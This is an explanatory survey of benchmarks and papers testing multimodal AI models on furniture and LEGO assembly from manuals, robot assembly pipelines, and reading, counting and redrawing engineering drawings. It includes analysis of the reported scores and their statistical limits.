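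SAM 2, a specialised model for following objects through video, had trouble with the same videos. It lost the parts so often that the regions it marked had an average overlap of 0.28 with the correct ones, where 1 is perfect. Chetan and colleagues also built an agent that wrote small programs to call SAM 2 and a multimodal model. The agent declined to answer 62% of the questions and answered 31% of the rest correctly.

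The Flat-Pack Bench and IKEA-Bench websites list no scores for models released since summer 2026, so it is unclear how much better newer models perform on either test.

### Shortcuts in the questions

Chetan and colleagues first tried to generate their questions automatically from the annotations, but a model could answer many of them without the video. In some, the still frame already showed the two matching parts in position. In others, the wrong options were easy to rule out by their shape or colour. Annotators therefore wrote the final questions by hand from 13 templates, with instructions to avoid such clues.

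The researchers then tested the finished questions without the video. People's accuracy fell from 94% to 43%, so the new questions did require the video. People without the video still scored slightly higher than the best model with it. Qwen2.5-VL-72B fell from 40.2% to 31.4%, almost entirely because its accuracy on tracking dropped from 45.5% to 21.0%. Its accuracy didn't change on ordering and rose by about five points on timing and mating. The model apparently got little or nothing from the video except on tracking.

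Its unchanged score on ordering led the researchers to suspect that the part numbers revealed some answers. When they shuffled the numbers, still without the video, the score fell from 40.7% to an average of 35.7% over three runs. The drop equals about eight questions, and the runs varied by several points. InternVL3-78B scored slightly higher after the shuffle, so I think this shortcut is plausible but not established.

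*From Instructions to Assistance* (Toschi, Brunello and colleagues, 2026) pairs manual pages with videos for 53 IKEA items, with 1,228 annotated steps. It tests eight older open models, each small enough to run on a single consumer PC. The models had to judge whether a step was complete and, in a separate task, whether the supplied pages contained the current step. No model scored above 60% on either task, where chance is 50%. Part of the difficulty may come from the labels, since the time spans that two annotators marked for the same steps overlapped by only about 70%.

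In the third task, the models saw two consecutive manual pages and had to give the number of the current step. Seven of them scored between 14% and 24%, no better than picking at random from the four steps that the pages showed on average. The eighth, MolMo, scored 79.6%. Toschi and colleagues attribute this to its spatial reasoning and its ability to point at objects in an image. But MolMo was at chance on both of the other tasks. In this one, the researchers always paired the correct page with the page after it. If the pages kept their order, the current step was always on the first page, and a model that guessed only from that page would have had about two steps to choose from. It would have scored roughly 50%, or higher if many pages showed only one step. Repeating the task with the previous page as the wrong one would show how much MolMo relied on position.

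## Robots that assemble objects from a manual

A robot that follows a manual has to work out where each part goes and then get it there. *Manual2Skill* (Tie, Sun and colleagues, 2025) splits this work into three stages. A multimodal model, GPT-4o, reads the manual and lists which parts join at each step. A second model estimates each part's 6D pose, which is three numbers for its position and three for its orientation. A motion planner then finds paths for two robot arms. Much stronger models than GPT-4o have come out since the paper appeared in February 2025.

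### Turning the manual into a graph

GPT-4o first receives the manual and a picture of the loose parts, in which an object detector has numbered each part. It gives every part a name and a role, such as a seat frame that supports the person sitting down. It then goes through the manual and works out which numbered parts each step joins. The result is an assembly graph, which shows how single parts combine into larger pieces. One of the worked examples in the prompts is a chair with six parts:

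((((backrest + seat) + side frame) + side frame) + beam + beam)

The six parts sit at the bottom of the graph. Step 1 joins the backrest and the seat, so lines run from both up to a new node for the combined piece. Step 2 joins that piece to one side frame, and step 3 adds the other. Step 4 adds two support beams to complete the chair, which is the top node. Extra lines link identical parts, such as the two beams, because they are interchangeable. Each step in building this chair depends on the one before it. If a graph has separate branches, the robot can build them in any order, which the step numbers in a manual don't show.

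Tie and colleagues count a node as correct only if it joins exactly the right pieces, and a graph as correct only if all its nodes are. On 50 IKEA items with at most six parts, GPT-4o got 62% of the graphs right, and its F1 for single nodes was 68%. Those figures are from the best of five runs, and the average run scored about five points lower. A method that joins all the parts in one step got 22% right, because some items have only one step. On 52 items with seven or more parts, GPT-4o's F1 was 13%, and on the four items with 14 or more it was zero.

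Even the result for small items depended on people cropping each manual page to the parts being joined. With whole pages, GPT-4o's F1 on these items fell from 68% to 43%, probably because of distracting screws, human figures and speech bubbles. The prompt also included a statement that the number of cropped pages equals the number of steps.

Models may get some nodes right with little help from the manual, because they already know how furniture such as chairs usually goes together. In *Retrieval-Augmented Robots via Retrieve-Reason-Act* (2026), GPT-4o reached an F1 of 45% on 102 IKEA items from the shapes of the parts alone, and 54% with the full manual.

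### Moving the parts

The pose model is a separate network, which Tie and colleagues trained on computer-generated drawings of chairs, tables and lamps. For each step it takes the drawing and a point cloud of each piece (a set of points on its surface), and predicts where every piece should be as seen from the drawing's viewpoint. The error in orientation is the angle

θ = arccos((tr(RᵀR̂) − 1) / 2)

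where R and R̂ are the true and predicted rotations, written as 3 × 3 matrices, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. If the prediction is perfect, RᵀR̂ has ones on its diagonal, the sum is 3 and the angle is 0. The angle can count a round leg as wrong when it has only turned about its own axis, so the share of parts in the right place is easier to interpret.

| Furniture | Average rotation error | Parts in the right place | Parts in the right place, earlier method |
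|---|---|---|---|
| Chairs | 12° | 86.8% | 26.8% |
| Lamps | 47° | 24.0% | 12.1% |
| Tables | 55° | 18.4% | 5.5% |

Without the drawing, the model put only 13.8% of chair parts in the right place. Some of that drop was inevitable, because the model has to give positions relative to the drawing's viewpoint, which it can't determine without the drawing.

To carry out a step, the system finds one real piece with a depth camera and uses it as a reference to convert the predicted poses into the robot's coordinates. A standard planning algorithm, RRT-Connect, then tries random movements from both the start and the target until the two sets join into a collision-free path.

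In a simulation without robot arms, where parts moved by themselves, the system assembled 29 of the 50 small items. The most common cause of failure was a wrong graph. The simulation probably allowed some error in position, since the system assembled 44% of the tables even though the pose model had placed few table parts correctly when tested separately.

On real arms, Tie and colleagues tried four IKEA items, with ten trials for each item and method. They report the average share of steps completed:

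| Item | With estimated poses | With the true poses |
|---|---|---|
| Flisat stool | 60% | 72.5% |
| Variera shelf | 80% | 85% |
| Sundvik chair | 68% | 80% |
| Knagglig box | 85% | 90% |

These averages don't measure how often the robot finished a piece of furniture. An average of 60% could mean that it completed six stools and failed at the first step in four other trials, or that it completed none. Using the true poses raised the averages by 5 to 12.5 points, and most of the remaining failures occurred because the planner found no clear path or the arm held a part awkwardly. None of the four items was a table or lamp, the categories in which the pose model did worst.

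The language model did a fairly small part of the work:

| Job | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Crop the manual pages | People |
| Number the parts in the picture | An object detector |
| Identify the parts and decide which ones join at each step | GPT-4o |
| Scan the shape of each part | People, with a phone app |
| Estimate where each part should go | The trained pose model |
| Find where the real parts are now | Two vision models, FoundationPose and Segment Anything |
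| Choose where to grip | Hand-written rules, with fixtures to hold flat boards |
| Find a path for the arm | RRT-Connect |
| Push the parts together | People |

The prompts for GPT-4o included an instruction to ignore nails and tools, and the robot didn't fasten anything. The experiment therefore shows that a language model's plan can guide real robot arms through part of an assembly, but not that a robot can unpack furniture and build it.

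### Why a correct final position can be impossible to reach

Most tests of assembly models compare the final positions of parts with the correct ones, so they miss errors in the order of assembly and in the path each part takes. A model may correctly predict where a gear sits on a shaft inside a housing, but the gear can't get in if the lid is already on. Even when the order is right, the wrong path can block a part. For example, a rod with a bent end may pass through a hole only if someone turns it on the way.

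*AssemblyBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also checks the path each part takes. Its dataset has 2,789 synthetic industrial objects with 2 to 20 parts each. A physics program finds a valid way to build each object by taking it apart, pushing on one part at a time until it comes free, and then reversing the sequence. Other software draws an IKEA-style diagram of each step, and GPT-4.1 writes a sentence to go with it. About 6% of the paths involve rotation, and 5% involve a long insertion into a hole or slot.

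The team also trained a model, AssemblyDyno, which uses the manual and the parts' point clouds to predict a path of 12 poses for each part. A physics simulator then moves the part at the speeds the path implies. The part may bounce off or get stuck if it hits something. The simulator compares the part's final position with the correct one. The table shows the share of about 280 test objects that each model assembled correctly. ManualPA, the earlier method, was designed for furniture.

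| Model | Order of parts | Correct final positions | Correct in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssemblyDyno | predicted | 34.6% | 13.6% |
| ManualPA | predicted | 33.6% | 1.8% |
| AssemblyDyno | given | 44.3% | 33.6% |
| ManualPA | given | 39.3% | 2.1% |

When AssemblyDyno and ManualPA had to predict the assembly order, they looked almost equal on final positions alone, but in the simulator AssemblyDyno assembled about 38 of the objects and ManualPA about 5. The paper's headline comparison, about 33% against 3%, applies only when the models are given the correct order, which a robot with a new manual would have to work out.

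The comparison also puts ManualPA at a disadvantage, because it predicts final positions but no paths. Li and colleagues gave it a simple rule that slides each part straight towards the object's centre without turning it. When they used the same rule with a version of AssemblyDyno that had no path prediction, it scored only 1.4%. The gap therefore reflects the learned paths rather than better final positions. A planner like the one in Manual2Skill might have found workable paths to ManualPA's positions, but Li and colleagues don't test this.

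Written instructions made no clear difference to the simulator result. AssemblyDyno scored 15.0% without them and 13.6% with them, a difference of about four objects. The simulation has no gravity or gripper, so a real robot would face further difficulties.

Language models that design objects can make the same kind of mistake. *DailyBrick* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) asked models to design LEGO objects with building instructions, then replayed the instructions brick by brick. GPT-6 Astra's finished designs were all structurally valid, but it scored 88% on the check of partly built stages. The score rose to 97% when a system traced each failed step to the design decision behind it and had the model revise that decision.

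### Asking a language model for the exact position

Manual2Skill used a specialised model to predict poses. *Brick-Composer* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general multimodal models could predict them directly. Its benchmark, BC-Bench, covers 1,013 steps in building 20 LEGO-style objects. At each step, the model receives views of the object from six sides before and after the new brick is added, with a red box around the new brick. It has to find that brick in a catalogue of those that remain. In a separate question, it receives the correct brick and has to give its coordinates and rotation matrix.

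GPT-5.4 chose the right brick in 44% of steps, the best result without extra training. Its errors averaged about 12 cm in position, or 15 times the distance between two adjacent LEGO studs, and 75° in rotation. It got both the brick and its exact pose right in only 0.18% of steps. The scoring allowed no tolerance, whereas real bricks would snap into place from slightly off, but 12 cm is too far off for that to help. The much smaller Gemma-3-12B chose the right brick in only 4% of steps but had smaller errors in both position and rotation. Recognising a part and placing it therefore seem to be fairly separate abilities, as describing a diagram and matching it to a scene were in the furniture tests.

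Liu and colleagues then asked the models to try again using feedback from a simulator, which showed the misplaced brick in red and gave how far off it was. This didn't help. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the average position error rose from 8.4 to 9.1 cm, and the share of fully correct steps fell from 0.36% to 0.27%.

Training helped much more. The table shows how Qwen3-VL-8B improved as the researchers added training data:

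| Training data | Position error | Fully correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 cm | 0.4% |
| About 3,900 steps from objects that people designed | 6.5 cm | 5.4% |
| The same, plus corrections of its own mistakes | 5.5 cm | 6.2% |
| The same, plus over 40,000 steps from random brick structures | 2.6 cm | 14.3% |

Most of the gain came from the extra examples. The feedback is also better than a robot would usually get, because the simulator can measure the size of an error only by using the correct placement.

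On its best object, the trained model got 42% of steps fully right. Each test step starts from a correctly built object, so earlier mistakes don't carry over. If the model had to build on its own work, and success at each step were independent of the others, it would get five steps in a row right about once in 80 attempts.

### Later systems

Manual2Skill left out screws and dowels. *Manual2Skill++* (Tie, Sun and colleagues, 2025), its direct successor, adds them to the graph as links between parts, each labelled with the type of connector and the holes it joins. The multimodal model receives the manual page and pictures of the parts with every possible attachment point labelled. For the first step of assembling a chair, it might answer that the step needs two dowels, one joining hole B on the side frame to hole E on the backrest and the other joining C to F.

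Gemini 2.5 Pro got all the connections right in 42 of 85 steps, GPT-4o in 24, and random pairing in 2. When the team replaced a manual step with a blank page, Gemini's total fell to 35. They describe this as robust, since the model could fill in what was missing. But if one step in each of the 21 manuals was blank, a model that failed all 21 and did as well as before on the other 64 would still get about 32 right, so Gemini probably recovered only three or four of the missing steps.

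Once the system has the matching holes, it needs no trained model to find the pose. It chooses the rotation R and shift t that minimise

Σ ( |Rxₐ + t − x_b|² + α |Rnₐ + n_b|² )

where xₐ and x_b are the positions of a pair of matching holes, nₐ and n_b are the directions they face, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term brings the holes together and the second makes them face each other. This put 94% of parts in the right place, compared with 25% for the original Manual2Skill pose model. The result is hard to square with Gemini's 42 correct steps out of 85 unless the pose test used mostly correct pairs. The method also needs exact 3D models of the parts, on which people had marked every attachment point.

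Tie and colleagues tested the final joining of parts only in simulation. They fixed one part to a table and started the other 2 cm above its target, with a random error of up to 3 mm. The best method, which used a simulated force sensor, succeeded in 74% to 82% of attempts at a single connection. The chair needs 22 connections, each with a 77% success rate. If the attempts were independent and the robot could not retry, it would finish the chair about 0.3% of the time.

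Other teams have worked with real robots but rely less on printed manuals. *BrickCraft* (2026) uses a real arm that learned from 865 demonstrations to assemble Duplo bricks of two shapes. Its manuals come from digital designs, so the robot doesn't have to interpret a printed one. *FurnitureVLA* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to assemble full-size furniture with two robot arms by imitating demonstrations. The model succeeded in 80% of simulated attempts across three types of furniture, compared with 48% for earlier methods, and the team also tried it on a real robot.

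*JARVIS* (2026) gives the language model a larger role than Manual2Skill did. The model receives a picture manual and an overhead view of the bricks, then writes short programs that call ready-made skills such as gripping and placing. It can look at the result and try again. Across 50 simulated LEGO tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1 scored highest of nine models, with 17.4 points out of 100. The scoring is lenient in places, since a brick within 5 cm of its target counts as completed. The newest OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in the test were GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which now have successors.

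Many of the failures began in planning, before the arm moved. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, identified only 25% of the required steps in its plans. Longer tasks were also much harder. On structures with fewer than 30 bricks, three leading models averaged 40 points when adding one or two bricks and 18 when adding three to five.

The models rarely recovered from mistakes such as a misplaced brick. In 25 tasks that the researchers deliberately disturbed, giving the models a chance to recover raised the average score from 54.7 to 55.1, and only 8 tasks improved. Lessons summarised from earlier tasks helped more than repeated reflection on the current task, though the gain over no reflection was at most about 1.9 points.

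## Answering questions about large engineering drawings

Multimodal models read the text on an engineering drawing well, but they do much worse when the answer depends on symbols or on how different parts of the sheet relate. LED-BENCH, which Li and colleagues published in October 2026, tests models with questions about complete sheets from mechanical, architectural and transportation engineering. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 52.65% of the questions correctly.

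### One question from sheet to answer

A model can read every character on a sheet correctly and still give the wrong answer. One of the sample questions about a plan of Apple's headquarters in *AECV-Bench* (Kondratenko, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) asks how many section view callouts the drawing contains. A section view shows a building as if it were sliced through, and a callout is the symbol on the plan that marks the slice and identifies the sheet that shows it.

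The model has to know what the callout symbol looks like, search the whole plan for it, and distinguish it from other labelled symbols. The correct answer is three, for the callouts labelled "P-10.00", "P-10.01/10.02" and "P-10.03". A model that counted sheet numbers would answer four, because the second label contains two of them. That would be a binding error, because both numbers belong to one symbol.

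Another question about the same plan asks for its scale. The model only has to find the title block and copy the scale given there, one inch to 64 feet.

### Reading text and counting symbols

Kondratenko and colleagues published results for ten models in January 2026. On 192 questions about 21 drawings, the top models got between 70% and 95% of the text-reading questions right, and between 60% and just under 80% of those on spatial relations. In a separate test, the models counted four kinds of object on 120 floor plans. The table shows how often three of them got the count exactly right:

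| Object | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrooms | 89% | 91% | 91% |
| Toilets | 82% | 76% | 76% |
| Doors | 39% | 28% | 16% |
| Windows | 34% | 27% | 16% |

Floor plans often have labels such as "Bedroom" or "WC" inside the rooms, so a model can count many bedrooms and toilets by reading the text. Doors and windows usually have no label. A door is drawn as an arc and a window as a break in the wall, though drafting styles vary.

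Gemini 3 Pro's door counts were exact 39% of the time and off by 15% on average. The inexact counts were therefore off by about 25% on average, or three doors in a house with twelve, which is too inaccurate for a builder ordering doors.

The counting rules may explain some of the errors. Under the prompt's rules, each leaf of a double door counted separately, French doors counted as windows, and adjoining windows counted as one. A model that recognised every opening but counted French doors as doors would get both the door and window totals wrong.

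Newer models still have trouble with floor plans. In *Counting Symbols on Technical Drawings*, Li, Yang and Xu (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1,574 counting questions. On one collection of floor plans, the three models scored 26%, 25% and 17%. On another, where the questions were about particular doors, such as bedroom doors, they scored 41%, 34% and 39%. These results don't mean that models have got worse at counting since January, because the drawings differ and the team limited the share of questions with small counts. Claude Opus 5 also ran with its reasoning switched off.

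A correct total can hide two mistakes that cancel out, such as a missed door and an unrelated arc counted as a door. For 722 of the questions, the team therefore checked where the models located each symbol. The boxes that GPT-5.6 Sol drew had an average overlap of 0.43 with the correct ones, where 1 is perfect, and the other two models reached about 0.3. Part of the shortfall could come from boxes that were only slightly off, because a small error in position lowers the overlap a lot when a symbol is tiny.

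Rewarding a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, for locating symbols as well as counting them raised its average overlap from 0.09 to 0.36 and its overall accuracy from 49% to 54%. But the model gained only two and three points on the two collections of floor plans.

### Relating the views of a machine part

Mechanical drawings add another difficulty, because they usually show the same part from several sides. A hole that appears as a circle in the front view may appear in the side view as two dashed lines, and the reader has to recognise it as the same hole. Kou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MechVQA*, published in May, collected 3,281 drawings from textbooks, handbooks and design platforms, with 20,778 questions. They held back about a tenth of the questions for testing. The table shows some of the results:

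| Task | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GLM-4.6V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read text and tables | 98% | 93% | 98% | 98% |
| Read dimensions and annotations | 88% | 85% | 79% | 87% |
| Calculate a dimension | 74% | 74% | 75% | 83% |
| Locate a view or feature | 64% | 63% | 56% | 63% |
| Relate several views | 58% | 60% | 54% | 62% |
| Work out how parts fit together | 46% | 60% | 62% | 60% |
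| All ten tasks | 77% | 75% | 71% | 79% |

The calculations are often simple. A typical question is how far the centre of a part's middle hole is from the part's left end. If the drawing gives a total length of 120 mm and a distance of 45 mm from the hole's centre to the right end, the answer is 75 mm. Matching each dimension to what it measures is harder. In this example, the model has to identify that the 45 mm runs to the centre of that hole and not to its edge or to another hole.

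The percentages imply that the test had only 44 questions on text and 50 on relating views. The gap in scores between those two tasks is far too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain the differences between models on either task.

Despite the high scores for text, a model may still be unable to transcribe a whole sheet correctly. When people checked the information that commercial models had extracted from the drawings, they had to correct the technical requirements in 44% of the audited cases and the number of views in 42%. A transcription is wrong if it contains any mistake, while a question is usually about only one entry.

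The way Kou and colleagues produced the answer key may also have raised the scores. For many questions, several models proposed answers, and the team kept a question only if a clear majority agreed. This removed questions the models disagreed on, which are probably among the hardest. If the majority was wrong, the key is wrong too, unless an expert caught the mistake when auditing a subset. The team reports no human score.

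Training on similar questions greatly improved the scores of Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model. It initially scored 60% overall and 20% on relating views. After training on the benchmark's other questions, it scored 85% and 64%, higher than any general model in the table. Its training and test drawings came from the same public sources, so the result doesn't show how well it would handle a particular factory's drawing conventions.

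Training can also introduce errors that hide what a model has learned. *Blueprint2CAD* (2026), a benchmark on matching engineering drawings to computer renders of parts, reports that a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained on one of the benchmark's tasks scored 24% on another, where chance was 25%. Yet in 54% of the questions, the model gave the letter immediately after the correct one. It had apparently counted the drawing itself as the first option, so it often found the right match but named the wrong letter.

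### Complete sheets from three fields

LED-BENCH has 107 sheets and 377 questions. Li and colleagues looked for sheets that people could read clearly and that supported several questions with definite answers. Annotators with an engineering background specified the questions, language models helped draft them, and the annotators checked the answers against the drawings.

A "medium" question might require combining a few notes or doing one calculation, while a "hard" one might require following a connection across the sheet, matching several views or applying several constraints together. Each model answered every question three times, and the average in the table weights the three fields equally. Kimi K2.5 was the best open model.

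| Model | Mechanical | Architecture | Transportation | Average | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 48.9% | 50.3% | 52.7% | 56.6% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.4% | 47.1% | 44.3% | 47.3% | 48.6% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 46.4% | 48.0% | 46.1% | 46.8% | 50.0% | 42.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.5% | 35.1% | 31.8% | 41.5% | 47.4% | 34.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.2% | 15.1% | 27.1% | 24.8% | 26.0% | 22.7% |

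All 11 models did worse on the hard questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol missed more than 40% of even the medium ones. Small differences between models mean little. GPT-5.6 Sol leads Qwen3.8-Max by one point on architecture, but with only 75 questions there, sampling error alone is about 11 points either way. GPT-5.6 Sol's average also varied from 50.0% to 54.2% across the three runs.

Gemini 3.5 Flash nearly matched GPT-5.6 Sol on mechanical drawings but fell far behind in the other two fields, where the images are much larger. Li and colleagues left image detail at each provider's default setting, so some of that drop may come from how the service shrank the sheets. The questions also differ between fields, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether shrinking contributed.

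The LED-BENCH results include no GPT-6 or Claude model, so the current best score may well be higher. GPT-6 models correctly answered roughly 90% to 95% of the reading questions that Zheng and colleagues wrote about civil engineering drawings, but those questions were multiple-choice and came with the relevant pages. LED-BENCH requires free-text answers and has no human baseline. The annotators' checks suggest that a careful engineer could answer the questions, but nobody measured how often an engineer would get every detail right in a limited time.

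### Whether the model judges can be trusted

LED-BENCH uses three language models to judge free-text answers. Each judge receives the question, the reference answer and the tested model's answer, but not the drawing or the tested model's name. An answer gets credit only if every essential part is right, and the majority verdict decides the result.

A human reviewer checked the judges by marking 90 answers without knowing their verdicts. The reviewer agreed with the judges' majority verdict on 86 answers, or 95.6%. Agreement was 97.2% when the three judges were unanimous and 89.5% when they split two to one.

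Some agreement would occur by chance, because most answers were wrong and two markers who often say "wrong" will often coincide. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Li and colleagues report a kappa of 0.902, which implies that the judges would have agreed on about 55% of answers by chance. The judges disagreed about 90% less often than chance would predict. With only 90 answers, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 89% to 98%, but errors of that size wouldn't change the main result.

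The reviewer worked from the same reference answers as the judges, so the check shows that the judges compare two texts reliably, but not that the reference answers are correct. If an annotator misread a drawing, the judges and the reviewer would both mark a correct answer wrong.

### How much of the failure is a matter of seeing

Li and colleagues counted how often each of their four kinds of error occurred in a sample:

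| What went wrong | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The model misread a text, number, symbol or shape | 12.1% |
| It read the detail but tied it to the wrong object | 17.2% |
| It found the right objects but got a connection, direction, order or match between views wrong | 47.3% |
| It had most of the evidence but combined or calculated it wrongly | 23.4% |

By this count, poor reading causes only about one error in eight. But the categories describe where an error showed up, and its cause may lie elsewhere. If a thin line is too blurred to follow, the model may connect the wrong two objects, and the error looks like a mistake about relations. The paper also doesn't give the sample size.

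An experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash gives more direct evidence. The models answered all 377 questions under four conditions, again with three runs each:

| What the model received or did | Average score | Change | Usual number of model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole sheet | 36.38% | – | 1 |
| The whole sheet and four overlapping crops | 49.34% | +13.0 points | 1 |
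| Located up to two likely regions, then reread them | 41.43% | +5.1 points | 3 |
| Searched for several relevant regions, then reread up to two | 49.74% | +13.4 points | 3 |

With the whole sheet alone, the models failed on 63.6% of the questions. The crops reduced that to 50.7%, so the share of failures that they removed, on balance, is

(63.6 − 50.7) / 63.6 ≈ 20%

Searching several regions removed 21% of the failures, so about a fifth of them probably came from not seeing the relevant detail well enough. Most of the rest would probably need better binding or reasoning.

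The true share could be higher, because crops don't guarantee a clear view. A crop half the length of a typical architectural sheet is still about 3,400 pixels long, and a service may shrink it again. The share could also be lower, because the crops may have helped for reasons other than sharpness. They also improved scores on mechanical drawings, which have a median length of only about 1,450 pixels and probably needed little shrinking. Showing a detail a second time, with less around it, may help a model detect it. The search method also gave the model two extra calls for reasoning.

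Choosing the wrong crop can lower accuracy. When models searched for likely regions and reread them, the average score on mechanical drawings fell from 44.1% to 36.5%. Rereading may have made the models rely on one view when the answer depended on several. The four fixed crops carry less of this risk because together they cover more of the sheet. They also needed only one call. Searching did best on architectural drawings, with 53.5%. Li and colleagues give only averages over the four models, so it isn't clear how much the strongest model gained.

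### Applying written requirements to a design

Besides reading a drawing correctly, an engineer has to check whether the design is allowed. DesignQA, a benchmark from 2024, tested this with about 1,450 questions based on the rules of Formula SAE, a competition in which students build racing cars. Models had to find the relevant rules, understand the terms in them and judge whether a design complied. GPT-4o and other models of the time could not reliably find the right rule in the rules document.

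Most later benchmarks focus on the drawing itself. LED-BENCH tells models not to use external standards, so it can't measure whether they know or apply them. MechVQA comes closer, because experts edited some of its drawings to remove a necessary dimension or insert a wrong one. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 78% of the questions about these anomalies and 83% of those about consistency and compliance with standards. AEC-Bench gives agents the drawings and written specifications of a building project and has them look for defects that the testers planted. Zheng and colleagues consider it the closest of the earlier tests to engineering practice.

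## Rebuilding and designing civil engineering drawings

CivilCADBench, which Zheng and colleagues published in November 2026, tests whether models can both read and produce civil engineering drawings. The best of the seven models tested, GPT-6 Astra, answered more than 93% of the questions about drawings correctly. When it had to design a changed version of a sheet, it got fewer than half of the new values right.

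Engineers need all of these abilities. Engineers who repair an existing bridge often have only the printed drawings, which they must redraw as an editable file before they can change them. Designers also make many new drawings by adapting old ones, for example to show a wider slab.

### What a print leaves out

A designer starts from parameters θ, such as the width of a slab, and follows the design office's rules, G, to draw a file F = G(θ). Printing turns the file into an image, π(F). The mapping π is many-to-one, so different files can produce exactly the same image. Printing discards the layers and breaks each dimension, which in the file is one object tied to what it measures, into a few separate lines and a number. The image also doesn't record how the values depend on each other. For example, a wider slab needs more reinforcement bars, but the image shows only the count for the original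 width.

The benchmark's three kinds of task require progressively more of this lost information. A model can answer a question using only what is printed. To rebuild a page, it has to recover the file F from the image. In the design task, it receives one page as an editable file, prints of the rest of the set and the new parameters θ′. It has to work out the rules from the existing pages to produce the changed sheet, F′ = G(θ′).

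### Questions about the sheets

There are 1,800 questions about single sheets and 383 that need several sheets. Each question has six options, more than one of which can be correct, and is scored by exact match, so a random guess has a 1 in 56 chance of being right.

Each wrong option matches a particular binding error. One question asks for the total steel weight of three types of girder segment in a bridge. The answer is the sum of three totals from three sheets:

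242,833.65 + 13,269,030.66 + 596,085.82 = 14,107,950.13 kg

One of the wrong options, 13,511,864.31 kg, leaves out the third type, and another leaves out the first, so a wrong choice can show which sheet the model missed.

GPT-6 Astra got 93.3% of the single-sheet questions right. On questions about several sheets, it scored 95.3% when it received the relevant pages along with two similar-looking ones, and 94.5% when it had to search the whole set, usually about 30 pages. On a sample of 122 questions, its score fell from 95.9% with the drawings to 11.5% with only the question and options.

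Some of Astra's remaining errors came from wrongly combining facts it had read correctly. One question was how many trees stand on certain parts of a road's central reservation, which runs across two planting plans. The trees are in groups of four. The first plan shows three groups and the second shows four, but one group appears on both, so the answer is (3 + 4 − 1) × 4 = 24. When Astra had to find the pages itself, it opened all four relevant pages and correctly answered six short questions about them, including which group appears on both plans, but it still counted that group twice and answered 28.

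### Why scores were lower on LED-BENCH

GPT-5.6 Sol got the best score on LED-BENCH, Li and colleagues' test of large drawings, with 52.65%. Astra scored about 41 points higher on CivilCADBench's single sheets, but it wasn't tested on LED-BENCH. GPT-5.6 Sol took both tests and scored 72.2% on the single sheets, so roughly half of the gap comes from Astra being a newer model and half from differences between the tests.

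The question format may explain some of the second half. LED-BENCH requires a free-text answer, whereas CivilCADBench includes the correct values among the options, so a model can look for each option on the sheet. But GPT-5.6 Sol can evidently manage without options when a question asks for one fact. Given the relevant pages, it correctly answered 83% of Zheng and colleagues' short-answer questions about individual facts.

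The type of drawing probably matters less. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 50.3% on LED-BENCH's transportation drawings, which are the closest in subject to CivilCADBench. The images are also similar in size, at least for the pages CivilCADBench uses for rebuilding. An A3 sheet at 200 dots per inch is about 3,300 pixels long, and the median transportation drawing in LED-BENCH is 3,400.

A more likely reason is that Li and colleagues deliberately chose questions that require combining evidence from across a sheet. They also left the models' reasoning effort at each provider's default, while Zheng and colleagues set it to high. The open model Qwen3.8-27B dropped even further between the tests, from 58.2% to 22.4%. The published scores aren't enough to separate these causes, but asking the CivilCADBench questions without their answer options would show how much the format matters.

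### Rebuilding an editable file

In the rebuilding task, an agent receives a black-and-white image of a page and writes code that redraws it as an editable file. The 232 pages come from bridge and tunnel projects, and half of them contain more than 523 objects, such as lines, hatched areas and labels. The agent can compare a preview of its file with the original image before it submits. It also receives the names of nine layers, including structure outline, reinforcement and centre lines, and must put each object on the correct layer.

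A program then compares the result with the designer's file. It lines up the two drawings and samples points every 0.25 mm along each curve. Geometry F1 counts a point as correct if the other file has one within 1 mm, and layer-aware F1 also requires both points to be on the same layer. Text and dimensions must be within 6 mm of the original, with wording at least 80% similar and identical numbers. The page score combines these measures:

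| Measure | Weight | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry F1 | 0.25 | 95.5 |
| Layer-aware F1 | 0.30 | 59.9 |
| Share of objects on any of the nine layers | 0.10 | not reported |
| Text F1 | 0.20 | 91.7 |
| Dimension F1 | 0.15 | 94.6 |

Zheng and colleagues checked the program by damaging the designers' own files, which score 100 when intact. Two of the faults changed only the layers and left the prints looking exactly the same. Moving every object to one layer lowered the average score to 81.0, and swapping reinforcement with outlines lowered it to 86.7. Shifting a whole page by 3 mm, which does no real harm, lowered the score only to 98.6.

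The layer faults lowered the score more than deleted text or changed digits did, but that doesn't show that they matter more to an engineer. The researchers chose to give layers 40% of the weight. The layer faults could also affect most of a page, while the faults in text and dimensions affected only 10% of the items.

The next table compares the six strongest models. The seventh, Qwen3.5-9B, could hardly rebuild a page at all.

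| Model | Single-sheet questions | Page score | Layer-aware F1 | Average steps per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 91.2 | 59.9 | 22 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91.5% | 90.4 | 58.9 | 31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.2% | 59.8 | 40.8 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 60.4% | 81.3 | 63.2 | 256 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 58.2% | 36.2 | 30.1 | 432 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 57.4% | 76.1 | 70.8 | 224 |

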